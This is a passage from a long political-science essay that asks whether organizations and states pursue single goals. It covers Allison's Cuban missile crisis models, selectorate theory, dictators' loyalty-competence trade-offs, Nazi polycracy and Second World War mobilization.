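A study by John Tsouderos of ten voluntary associations shows how hard it is to establish that an organization's goal is survival or growth. Sills reports that Tsouderos tracked their membership, income, spending, property and administrative staff over time. After a period of growth, membership began to fall, and income later fell too, yet spending, property and the number of administrators kept rising slowly. This fits poorly with the idea that an association maximizes its own growth, because these associations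 were hiring while they lost members and income. It fits Michels better, since the administrators may have been serving their own interests, but they may also have been trying to win the members back.

Most of the other organizations seem to have added goals while keeping their old ones. The Red Cross took on blood donation but still helped in disasters. The TVA adopted its allies' farm policies but still generated power. Large companies have added goals to their shareholder letters over the decades. The main exceptions are organizations whose first purpose had become impossible or unnecessary, such as the polio foundation. Even there, the wish to survive did not determine the new purpose, since O'Connor could have kept his volunteers busy with mental health, arthritis or birth defects.

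The best evidence of real convergence would come from organizations that had to choose between their stated aims and their own survival and growth. Suppose donors offered to double a cancer charity's income if it gave up cancer research and ran a lottery instead. If charities routinely accepted such offers, survival and growth would be their goal in the strong sense. If they refused, or split over the question, survival would be a means to other aims. The American Anti-Slavery Society did split, some twenty years before the Emancipation Proclamation, over a policy dispute that an organization devoted to its own survival would have had strong reason to settle.

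## Do governments act as single decision-makers?

A government consists of many agencies, each with its own budget, rules and allies to protect, but people routinely describe it as one agent, saying that Moscow feels threatened or Washington wants a deal. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison examined this habit by explaining the Cuban missile crisis in three different ways. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade.

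### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison's rational actor model treats a government as one person with a consistent set of goals, who lists the options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. Kennedy's advisers, known as the ExCom, considered doing nothing, negotiating, making a secret offer to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, invading, bombing the missile sites and blockading the island. On this model, the United States chose the blockade because it was firm but stopped short of an attack. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any fighting would start in the Caribbean, where the American navy was far stronger.

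Analysts who use this model reason backward from an action to the goal it would best serve. Two of them inferred that Khrushchev wanted to overcome the American lead in nuclear weapons. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba, but he also sent longer-range ones that were more expensive and easier to spot. This inference is reasonable, but it derives the goal from the action that the goal is supposed to explain, so it cannot pass the prediction test by itself.

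The organizational process model borrows from Cyert and March's theory of the firm. It describes a government as a loose alliance of organizations whose routines determine what leaders know and what they can order. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its proposal included airports, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantanamo. Its manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, which seemed to require extensive bombing. No one established until the second week that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. This made the narrow strike a real option, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

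Routines also affected when President Kennedy learned of the missiles. On October 4 the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a plane over western Cuba. The successful flight did not take place until October 14, partly because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force spent days arguing over whose pilots would fly it.

In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different stakes and unequal power, and may be one that none of them set out to choose. In September Kennedy had publicly denied that Cuba had offensive missiles and promised to act if any appeared, while Republicans were making Cuba their main issue in the coming congressional elections. He could hardly do nothing, even though his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued at first that the missiles made little military difference. The three advisers Kennedy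 trusted most then supported the blockade: McNamara, the president's brother Robert, and presidential aide Theodore Sorensen. Allison thought Kennedy might well have chosen the air strike if any one of several such circumstances had been different.

The explanations are partly compatible because they address different parts of the decision. A unified government might have preferred a blockade to an invasion for the reasons the rational actor model gives. But that model does not easily explain why the narrow air strike was missing from the list of options when Kennedy chose.

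### What the archives changed

Khrushchev ordered 16 missile-carrying ships home early on October 23, about eight hours after Kennedy announced the blockade on television. Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute To Midnight*, plotted the ships' positions and found that the two supposedly facing American warships on October 24 were more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line and sailing away by the time Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that "the other fellow just blinked." Dobbs lists the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, among the books that repeated the traditional story that Soviet ships stopped at the last moment as American warships waited for them.

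This correction makes the Soviet side look more like a single decision-maker. Khrushchev let five ships that were only hours from a Cuban port continue, including one carrying nuclear warheads, and turned back ships the Americans might have caught. The American side looks less like a single decision-maker, because the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, received inconclusive reports throughout the night that ships were turning around but didn't tell the Navy's command center until 10:40 the next morning. The State Department warned Moscow that American ships would drop practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, but nobody passed the warning on to the submarine crews, who had nuclear torpedoes on board.

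Allison's account of where the Navy placed its blockade line is better supported. Early accounts said that Kennedy overruled the Navy and drew the line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison doubted this because the place where sailors boarded a freighter fit the Navy's original line, 500 miles out. The Naval History and Heritage Command's chronology, *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, records Soviet merchant ships still stopping at a 500-mile line on October 31. This supports Allison on the line's location but not on the reason for it, since Kennedy may have changed his mind. The distance also mattered less than Allison believed, because the missile ships had already turned around.

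We now also know that Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, a trade that Allison had presented as unacceptable in the middle of a crisis in his rational actor account. The Soviets had also brought dozens of nuclear-tipped cruise missiles to Cuba and moved some near Guantanamo, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. So the invasion that American generals favored would have been far more dangerous than they realized. A single perfectly rational person with the same intelligence reports could have made the same error, so it doesn't show that the government was divided.

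### Does an official's job determine his view?

Allison's politics model includes the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that the positions officials take depend on the offices they hold. He thought this rule was highly reliable for budgets and weapons purchases. When Congress investigated the B-36 bomber, for example, an admiral called it a bad gamble, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets. For other decisions, Allison expected personality and past commitments to matter as well.

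As a small test, the table compares the options that participants in the missile crisis supported, according to Allison, with the view one might have expected from someone in their job.

| Participant | Job | View the job suggests | Option supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads of the armed services | Force | Invasion |
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of Defense | Force | No action, then blockade |
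| Roswell Gilpatric | McNamara's deputy | Force | Blockade |
| Paul Nitze | Assistant Secretary of Defense | Force | Air strike |
| Dean Rusk | Secretary of State | Diplomacy | Air strike |
| John McCone | Director of the CIA | Unclear | Air strike |
| Robert Kennedy | Attorney General | Unclear | Blockade |
| Dean Acheson | None (former Secretary of State) | None | Air strike |

The job suggests a clear view in five of the eight rows, but that view matches the person's actual one in only two of them. The country's chief diplomat wanted to bomb, and the head of its military establishment did not. This is a single unusual case, and the expected views are guesses that another reader could dispute. In an ordinary budget fight, the same people might have taken the positions Allison's saying implies.

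A larger test would need people who knew only the officials' jobs to predict their positions before anyone looked up what the officials had said. It would also have to separate the effect of the job from the reasons someone got it. If presidents put hawks in charge of the Defense Department, defense secretaries will tend to be hawks even if the job has no influence on them. Following the same people as they move between departments would help, because a change of view after a change of job is harder to attribute to how presidents choose staff.

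Krasner (1972) makes a similar objection to the politics model as a whole in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. The president chooses most of the players and sets the terms on which they bargain, so an apparent contest between departments may largely reflect the president's own values. This fits the ExCom well. Kennedy picked its members, who saw themselves as representing him and not their departments, and his brother Robert's influence had nothing to do with running the Justice Department.

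The president's control has limits, however. He can decide who takes part in a discussion, but he cannot order a narrow air strike that nobody has planned. President Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed until you gave up and finding it just as it was before. Krasner's argument is strongest for the few questions on which a president spends his own time, and most of what a government does never reaches him.

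### Different goals or poor coordination?

Two decades after *Essence of Decision*, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complained that it is often hard to tell what the models assume, and that many of Allison's hypotheses do not follow from them. They sorted models of government by four questions:

- Is there one decision-maker or several?
- If there are several, do they share the same goals?
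- Are they perfectly rational?
- Do they have complete information?

The rational actor model is easy to classify because it assumes a single, perfectly rational decision-maker who knows everything relevant. Bendor and Hammond think it is much too simple, because uncertainty about what rivals can and will do is central to international politics. The organizational and political models are harder to tell apart and can end up in the same category, because Allison discusses the limits of human reasoning and conflicts over goals in both. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition, Bernstein contends that the revision left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

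The most useful of Bendor and Hammond's questions for judging whether a government has one goal is whether its members share their goals. They point out that people who want exactly the same thing can still fail to act together if each sees a different part of the situation and their reports are unreliable. For example, presumably nobody in Washington or Moscow wanted a submarine captain to mistake the depth charges, which were meant as a signal, for an attack, but the message did not get through. In the quarrel over who would fly the spy plane, however, the goals themselves conflicted, since the CIA and the Air Force each wanted control of such flights for itself.

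An outsider who sees only muddled behavior cannot tell these cases apart, so muddle is weak evidence that a government has several goals.

### Do rivals punish a divided state?

Realists in international relations treat states as single actors because they think rivalry between states limits how much quarrels among officials can affect a state's conduct. Allison's models do not address this effect of rivalry. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. He argued that because no world government protects states, those that manage their affairs badly lose ground to rivals, and others copy the ones that do well. John Mearsheimer likewise treats the great powers as rational actors that put their own survival first.

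This is mainly a claim about broad patterns, such as whether states form alliances against a rising power, and not about where a navy puts its blockade line. According to E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Allison assumes that senior officials look after their own interests, much as Waltz assumes states do. Allison's account therefore still relies on single-minded actors, but they are officials instead of states.

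The realist argument, like the argument that competition forces firms to maximize profit, depends on how often failure is fatal and whether those that fail are the ones the argument predicts. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) observed that scholars had often assumed survival to be states' primary goal but had never systematically studied how often or why states die. According to unsigned student notes on the article from Knowt, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, where death means formally losing control of foreign policy to another state. This figure is secondhand and may not be exact. In a later book, Fazal uses another measure and finds that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

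That is a high death rate, but it selects for unity only weakly. Suppose the world of 1816 had 50 unified states and 50 divided ones, and 18 of the unified states and 30 of the divided ones later disappeared. Nearly half of all states would be gone, yet the unified share would have risen only from 50 percent to 62 percent, or 32 of the 52 survivors. It could have risen further only if division had been far more deadly than this, or if the survivors had also learned to be unified.

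Fazal's explanation of which states die makes even this example generous. She argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are in the most danger. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A unified buffer state could therefore disappear while a badly divided state on a remote island might last for centuries. Knowt also reports that Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, which is a problem for the idea that conquest weeds out badly run states.

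Realists can fairly reply that counting state deaths understates the pressure on states, because states that survive their mistakes still lose wars, territory and trade, and their leaders lose office. But a defeated state may reform its army without settling any disagreement about what the army is for.

States have rarely disappeared since 1945, and violent state death has almost stopped. Fazal connects this with a norm against conquest and warns that violent state deaths could become common again if the norm erodes. If fear of conquest had been holding states together, they should have become less unified once the fear eased, and there is some evidence that they did. *Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths 2014) finds that secessionist movements became significantly more common after 1945, and attributes this partly to changes in security that made independence more attractive.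 But secessionism is only one form of disunity, and its rise is little evidence of whether officials in the capital agree with each other.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as a state and as a death. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, criticize the standard list of states for requiring diplomatic relations with Britain and France, and for excluding many mid-sized states before 1920. The counts can miss the deaths of states that aren't on the list. Lemke, in *How States Die*, uses a different definition, under which Somalia died in 1991, when its government collapsed. Deaths of this kind are better evidence for the realists, because internal division destroys the state. They suggest that a state needs enough unity to keep its factions from destroying it, which is much less than having a single goal.

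### When does a state have a goal?

The American government was not unified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though grave danger focused the president's full attention on a single problem. Leaders in 1914 also lacked complete control, despite the danger they faced. Allison argues that the Russian army's plans left Tsar Nicholas II a choice between mobilizing fully and not mobilizing at all, when a partial mobilization might have been less likely to start a war.

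It is reasonable to say that a state has a goal when almost everyone with influence over a decision wants the same outcome, or when a leader cares enough to insist on it and the options differ so much that other disagreements hardly matter. Avoiding conquest usually qualifies, as do a few major decisions in a crisis, such as whether to tolerate missiles in Cuba. The description works much less well for weapons budgets, the timing of decisions and how agencies carry them out, where the outcome often depends on which organization has the job. In October 1962 it made sense to say that the United States wanted the missiles out of Cuba, but much less sense to say that it wanted its blockade line 500 miles out, because the Navy wanted the line there and, by most accounts, the president wanted it closer.

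## Can an absolute ruler give a state one goal?

If any state pursues a single goal, it seems most likely to be a dictatorship, since its goal could be whatever the dictator wants. An absolute ruler cannot be voted out and can imprison an admiral who ignores an order, whereas President Kennedy had to reckon with voters, Congress and armed services that followed their own plans. But a dictator still needs people to command his troops, collect his taxes and guard him, and these people can ask for something in return.

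### Whose support does a ruler need?

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory, which describes every government in terms of two groups. The selectorate, of size *S*, is the people with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be all the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen generals, ministers and police chiefs. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the election rules determine how many votes a winning coalition needs.

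A ruler can spend the budget on public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to people he chooses. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give the example of a ruler with $1,000, which would buy either a public good worth $20 to every citizen or cash for his supporters. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give each of them $100, and they prefer the cash. If he needs 100, he can give each of them only $10, and they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the cash comes to $20 each, the same value as the public good.

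The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office, because they can't achieve anything else without it. Two rulers with this goal may run their countries very differently, so knowing only what a ruler wants isn't enough to predict what the state will do.

### What loyalty costs

A member of the winning coalition knows he has a place in it. A rival can promise him more, but nothing binds the rival to keep that promise, and once in power he will bring in people he likes or trusts better. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place under the new ruler is *W/S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the ruler needs 50 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1 in 20, so most supporters would rather stay with the current ruler.

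A simplified case, built for illustration, shows how much this loyalty saves the ruler. It leaves out public goods and personal ties. The budget is *R* each year, the ruler spends *z* of it on his coalition, and a discount factor *d* gives the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. A loyal supporter receives *z/W* every year. To win him over, a rival offers his whole budget once, so a defector receives *R/W* in the first year. After that the rival spends only *z*, as the old ruler did, and the defector has a chance of *W/S* of still being there to share it. The ruler has to spend just enough to make the two offers equal:

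*z/W · 1/(1 − d) = R/W + d/(1 − d) · (W/S) · z/W*

which gives

*z = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)*

Suppose the budget is $100 million, *d* is 0.9, and the ruler needs the support of 50 of 1,000 people. He must spend about $10.5 million a year, or $209,000 per supporter, a stream of payments worth about $2.09 million today. A defector would receive $2 million at once plus a 1-in-20 chance of $209,000 a year from then on, worth another $94,000, so the two offers match. If the ruler needed 500 of the 1,000 people, he would have to spend about $18.2 million a year.

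| Discount factor | Spending if *W/S* is 0.05 | Spending if *W/S* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1.1 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.9 | $10.5 million | $18.2 million |
| 0.5 | $51.3 million | $66.7 million |

Even a ruler with a tiny coalition cannot keep everything. However small *W/S* becomes, spending never falls below *R(1 − d)*, which is $10 million when *d* is 0.9. In this example, the supporters' patience matters more than the size of the coalition. Patient supporters let the ruler keep more because they care more about a secure place in the coalition than about one large payment.

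The ruler's advantage depends on supporters expecting him to stay in power. Suppose everyone knows that he will die within the year and that his successor will choose a new coalition. A loyal supporter then has the same 1-in-20 chance of a place in next year's coalition as a defector, so the ruler has to match the rival's whole offer and spend all $100 million. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) expect an ailing ruler to enlarge his coalition instead, because his successor will bear much of the cost.

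With a small coalition and patient supporters, though, the ruler keeps nearly 90 percent of the budget to spend as he likes. He has far more freedom than the president of the umbrella company had, and his state looks much like one with a single goal. In Ronald Wintrobe's book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, dictators maximize a weighted average of power and personal consumption, according to a review in The Independent Review (1999). Wintrobe calls a dictator who cares only about power a totalitarian and one who cares only about consumption a tinpot. The model assumes that each dictator trades power against consumption at a fixed rate, but a real dictator might be as inconsistent as anyone else.

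The ruler's freedom also depends on his supporters wanting only money, but a general may insist on a larger army, and a bishop on control of the schools. If the ruler wins their support with promises about policy, the state takes on their goals along with his, much as the firm does in Cyert and March's theory.

### Do larger coalitions really get better government?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the four political scientists tested the theory on dozens of outcomes, from government spending to infant mortality, and coalition size seemed to explain most of them. Because democracies have large winning coalitions, the political scientists had to show that the effect came from coalition size rather than another feature of democracy.

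The book's analysis used only the part of the democracy score that *W* and *S* could not predict, so all the variation that democracy and coalition size share counted in favor of coalition size. The usual method puts both variables into one regression, which estimates the effect of each without the variation they share. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) proved that the book's method gives coalition size the same estimated effect as leaving democracy out altogether.

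They then repeated the analysis with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 results, 28 lost statistical significance, and 5 remained significant but changed sign. Government spending, for example, had seemed to rise with coalition size but now appeared to fall. The book had put the gain in life expectancy from the largest coalitions at nearly 13.5 years. Clarke and Stone found this more than four times too large, which leaves a gain of little more than three years.

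Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of their method but not the conclusion drawn from it. In new tests that controlled for the other parts of democracy, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

The two sides disagree partly about what to hold constant. A general democracy score reflects, among other things, how many people a leader has to satisfy, so holding it constant removes some of what the theory is about. To separate out that part, researchers have to judge which features of democracy belong to coalition size, and if they include too many, they could credit *W* with the effects of a free press or independent courts.

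The measures themselves are a bigger problem for judging how free a ruler is. In the original data, *W* took only five values and *S* only three, and the correlation between *W* and *W/S* was 0.99. The data could therefore hardly distinguish the claim that large coalitions get more public goods from the claim that a low *W/S* makes supporters loyal, and the ruler's ability to keep most of the budget depends on the second claim. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of *W/S*, 10 results significantly contradicted the theory, 2 supported it, and 17 were inconclusive. They acknowledged that the theory might still be right and the data flawed.

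Newer measures are better but do not settle the question. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds one from the V-Dem project's expert ratings of political systems. It generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, even among nondemocratic regimes. The result for nondemocratic regimes is the most useful, because it cannot simply reflect the difference between dictatorship and democracy. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are two of the theory's founders, so an independent test would be more convincing.

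*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) measures support coalitions more directly, using the judgments of about 1,000 country experts on who supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Autocracies had smaller coalitions than democracies on average, but autocratic coalitions varied widely in size, and formal institutions explained only part of the variation. Researchers who infer the size of a dictator's coalition from whether he has a party or a legislature will therefore often get it wrong. Autocratic coalitions also grew larger and more diverse during the twentieth century, so a modern dictator may have more kinds of people to please than a king did in 1800.

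### The threat from inside

In selectorate theory, a ruler who pays supporters enough always survives, but real dictators are often overthrown. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik compiled data on how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds left by unconstitutional means, and members of their own regime removed more than two-thirds of those, or nearly half of all the dictators in the data. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years, though a few lasted almost fifty.

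Svolik explains this as a problem of power-sharing. The ruler's allies helped him to power and expect a share of it, but he can use his position to take more than they agreed. No court will enforce their bargain, so the allies' only protection is a credible threat to overthrow him. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, this struggle can lead to a contested dictatorship, where the allies are still strong enough to restrain the ruler, or an established one, where he has gathered too much power for them to do so. The policies of a contested dictatorship should reflect what several people want. Established dictatorships are better candidates for a state with one goal, but many rulers fall before they establish one.

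Rulers also change their coalitions in response to threats. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predicted that a ruler who mainly fears a popular uprising will enlarge his coalition and provide more public goods, while one who mainly fears a coup will purge disloyal members and shrink his coalition. They estimated each ruler's risk of revolt and of coup from his health, his experience, the economy and the country's institutions. The estimated risks predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did, which fits the idea that rulers act before the threat arrives. When both risks were high, a ruler had to guess which was greater, and institutions became volatile.

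The result of this form of the pressure test depends on where the pressure comes from. A ruler threatened by a general can make his government more unified by removing the general, but a ruler threatened by a crowd has to satisfy more people, who will probably want more kinds of things.

Unified coalitions do not seem to help regimes survive either. Knutsen and colleagues found that regimes last longer when their supporters come from several social groups, mainly because such regimes are less vulnerable to revolution and civil war. Long-lived regimes may also have more time to attract different groups, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because coalitions varied much more between regimes than within the lifetime of any one regime. If the finding holds, competition among regimes tends to remove those whose supporters are most alike.

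### Able ministers and honest ones

A ruler who has overcome his allies and no longer has to share power still needs officials to carry out his wishes. This creates a principal-agent problem that is unusual because the agent can try to become the principal, as the political scientist Scott Gehlbach observes about a model he is developing. A dictator has to worry that his minister will take over the country, a more serious threat than a manager spending an owner's money on a grand office.

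*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) argues that rulers choose mediocre officials because a capable minister can judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, which makes him dangerous. Suppose that one plot in five is strong enough to succeed if a minister joins it. Joining a successful plot would earn him $10 million, and joining a failed one would be as bad for him as losing $10 million. A minister who can't tell the plots apart would lose $6 million on average by joining, so he always refuses. A minister who can tell them apart joins only the strong ones, which the ruler most needs him to refuse.

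Threatening a potential traitor with a worse punishment wouldn't help, because the ruler can punish him only if the ruler survives the plot. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, accept less competent officials to get more loyal ones. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gives another reason for this choice. In its model, an incompetent official has worse prospects outside the ruler's service, so he works harder to keep the ruler in power.

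These models are simple. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the two economists who wrote the vizier paper, calls that paper's model a toy model, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor guide to exact forecasts. A ruler with a strong hold on power, or one who faces a dangerous foreign enemy, may still choose the best general available. But if the models are roughly right, a dictator can bring his government closer to a single goal by choosing less capable ministers, who share his aims or at least depend on him but carry out his orders badly.

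Fear also makes it hard for a ruler to find out what is going on. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), a chapter of Wintrobe's book, opens with the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. An emperor learns little about his playing by winning, and he can't tell from cheers whether his subjects love him. The more severely he punishes dissent, the less he can learn from their praise. Wintrobe concludes that repression alone cannot make a ruler secure, and in a summary of his ideas (Wintrobe (2001)) he calls this insecurity the starting point of his analysis.

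*Is there really a dictator's dilemma*, a formal study from 2025, examines whether repression must leave the ruler worse off. In this model, the opposition decides whether to challenge a ruler, and a challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not called out his security forces. Repression makes it harder for the ruler to know how popular he is, so he may call out his forces when nobody threatens him or keep them at home when somebody does. But it also hides his popularity from his opponents, and the forces are easier to call out in a more repressive state. The ruler may therefore be safer overall even though he knows less.

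A ruler can be secure in power and still fail to get what he wants because he knows too little. Suppose he orders every province to build schools and dismisses any governor who misses the target. Every governor will report success, and the ruler will not know whether the schools exist or which governors to send more money. Managers in Cyert and March's firm also slanted their reports, but a governor who may go to prison has much more reason to lie than a manager who risks a smaller budget.

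### Rival agencies under Hitler

Adolf Hitler had about as much formal power as any modern ruler. When President Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler added the president's powers to his own as chancellor, and the army swore an oath to him personally. The cabinet stopped meeting in 1938. Yet many of his government's agencies had overlapping duties and no regular way to settle disputes. The Foreign Ministry, a Nazi Party office under Alfred Rosenberg and a separate bureau under Joachim von Ribbentrop all worked on foreign policy, and Ribbentrop negotiated a naval treaty with Britain in 1935, before he became foreign minister.

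Historians call such a system a polycracy. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Polycracy As An A-System Of Rule* traces the term to the German official Johannes Popitz. Franz Neumann, a political theorist who fled Germany, had already described Nazi rule during the war as a struggle among the party, the army, the civil service and big business, each of which made and enforced its own rules. On his account, Hitler's main role was to approve the compromises these groups reached.

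Some historians thought the rivalry served Hitler. Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that it strengthened him because only he could resolve it, and Norman Rich called him "master in the Third Reich". Others thought it had escaped his control. Williamson's *Was Hitler a Weak Dictator* cites Hans Mommsen, who called Hitler "in many ways a weak dictator".

Mommsen accepted that the regime could not have held together without Hitler, but denied that this meant Hitler effectively steered it. Officials did not communicate with one another, so each was free to act on his own initiative, and their aims conflicted more and more sharply. Mommsen did not think Hitler had arranged this mainly to divide and rule. The historian Richard Evans, in *The Nature of the Third Reich*, likewise lists Hitler's laziness and his reliance on personal contacts among the features of his informal rule.

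These views are easier to reconcile if one separates why the rivalry arose from whether it helped Hitler get what he wanted, since a ruler can benefit from a rivalry that grew out of his laziness or lose control of one he started on purpose. Egorov and Sonin's argument also gives any dictator a reason to tolerate rivalry despite the wasted effort, because a minister who controls only part of a policy area is a less dangerous plotter than one who controls all of it.

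Ian Kershaw's explanation gives Hitler a central role without requiring him to direct everything. He took it from a 1934 speech in which Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told his audience not to wait for orders but to work "towards the Führer". Hitler usually stated his aims in broad terms, such as the removal of the Jews or the conquest of "living space". Times Higher Education's *Was Hitler an author of evil* explains that this invited officials to compete with their own proposals, and that those matching his presumed wishes could win approval. Decrees often confirmed what officials had already begun, according to a University of Oregon summary of Kershaw's argument.

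This process resembles Alchian's account of markets, in which competition selects among firms regardless of their motives. Officials might want promotion, a larger department or revenge on a colleague, but Hitler's approval determined whose plans went ahead. The state could therefore move in one direction even though its members wanted different things. The rivalry did not make the regime less destructive, because officials gained favor by proposing harsher measures and had little to gain from restraint. Mommsen thought this competition drove the regime's growing radicalism.

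Someone who knew Hitler's ideology could have predicted that persecution would get worse and that Germany would try to expand eastward, but would have had much more trouble predicting which agency would act, when, or by what means. The regime did worse on the trade-off test, because no one had the job of weighing one agency's work against another's. In the later 1930s, for example, the security police pressed German Jews to emigrate while the tax and currency authorities took most of the property they would have needed to gain entry elsewhere, and both agencies could claim to be working toward the Führer.

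Hitler was an extreme case of a ruler who avoided administration. Kershaw (1993), in *Working towards the Führer*, compares him with Stalin, who became a despot by controlling the Communist Party's secretariat and who intervened far more in the details of government. Officials under a ruler like Stalin have to guess less about what he wants, but he has to rely on frightened officials for information about many more subjects.

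## How close did states at war come to a single goal?

The German agencies that worked against each other in the 1930s did so in peacetime. In a total war, every part of a government has the same enemy, and nearly everyone stands to lose a great deal if that enemy wins. Large states therefore probably came closest to having a single goal during the Second World War. At the time, an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) called total victory the nation's only objective, ahead of every individual and group interest.

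### Half of everything

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared how much of their national income the great powers spent on the war.

| Military share of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
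| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

The Soviet figures use prewar prices. During the war, weapons became much cheaper in the Soviet Union and food became more expensive, so the Soviet share would be far lower at wartime prices. Harrison has no 1944 figure for Germany but thinks Germany's share probably reached three quarters before its economy collapsed.

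Equal shares did not mean equal sacrifice. Combining these shares with Harrison's estimates of total output gives a rough idea of what each country had left for everything except the war. In the United States that remainder was about as large in 1944 as in 1939, because the economy had grown so fast. It fell by about a third in Britain between 1939 and 1943, and by more than half in Germany. It fell by about two-thirds in Japan by 1944 and in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942, though the Soviets had also lost a large territory to the invasion. (These figures ignore foreign aid and what Germany and Japan took from the countries they occupied.)

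A high share is evidence that a government put the war far ahead of other aims, but not that its parts worked together well. Historians once thought that the most centrally planned economies mobilized most. Harrison points out that Soviet mobilization peaked amid administrative chaos, and that central control returned only after the war had turned in the Soviet Union's favor. Japan's economy became highly centralized, yet its share was below Britain's in every year from 1940 to 1943.

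Danger alone did not bring convergence either. Italy's military share never exceeded 23 percent, and it stagnated even as the war reached Italian soil. Harrison attributes this mainly to a blockade that cut off coal, oil and other imports, so Italy's leaders may have wanted to do far more than they could. The pressure test can't distinguish a state with divided aims from one that is short of supplies.

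### When every order is urgent

The United States is the best case for studying how a shared objective turned into decisions, because its officials left detailed records of their disputes. The government first steered materials to war production with priority ratings, which required suppliers to fill highly rated orders before ordinary ones.

Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month. It has top-rated orders for 30 tons and ordinary orders for 120, so it fills every top-rated order and uses the remaining 70 tons for ordinary orders. If the top-rated orders then grow to 180 tons, the mill can't fill them all, and it can't use the rating to decide which 100 tons to roll.

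This happened because the people who wanted the goods also assigned the ratings. *Full Tide of War*, a history of American war administration, reports that the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, left purchasing to the armed services and other agencies. It had to let them issue priority ratings as well. Orders with the top rating went first, so an officer who gave his a lower one sent it to the end of the line. Each officer could give his order the top rating in the sincere belief that it was vital.

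A manufacturer with too many top-priority orders for parts had to fill the earliest ones first. The Navy could therefore receive electrical equipment for ships that would not be launched for another year while the Army waited for something it needed at once. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped for short periods because they ran out of materials.

Ratings also encouraged everyone to ask for too much. According to HistoryNet, procurement agencies signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share. Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone."

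### More than the economy could make

The services' programs were also too large in total. The board's new Planning Committee, led by the economist Robert Nathan, first met on February 20, 1942. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record an estimate that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion. Schedules already totaled $47 billion, and Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, had decided to aim for that figure anyway.

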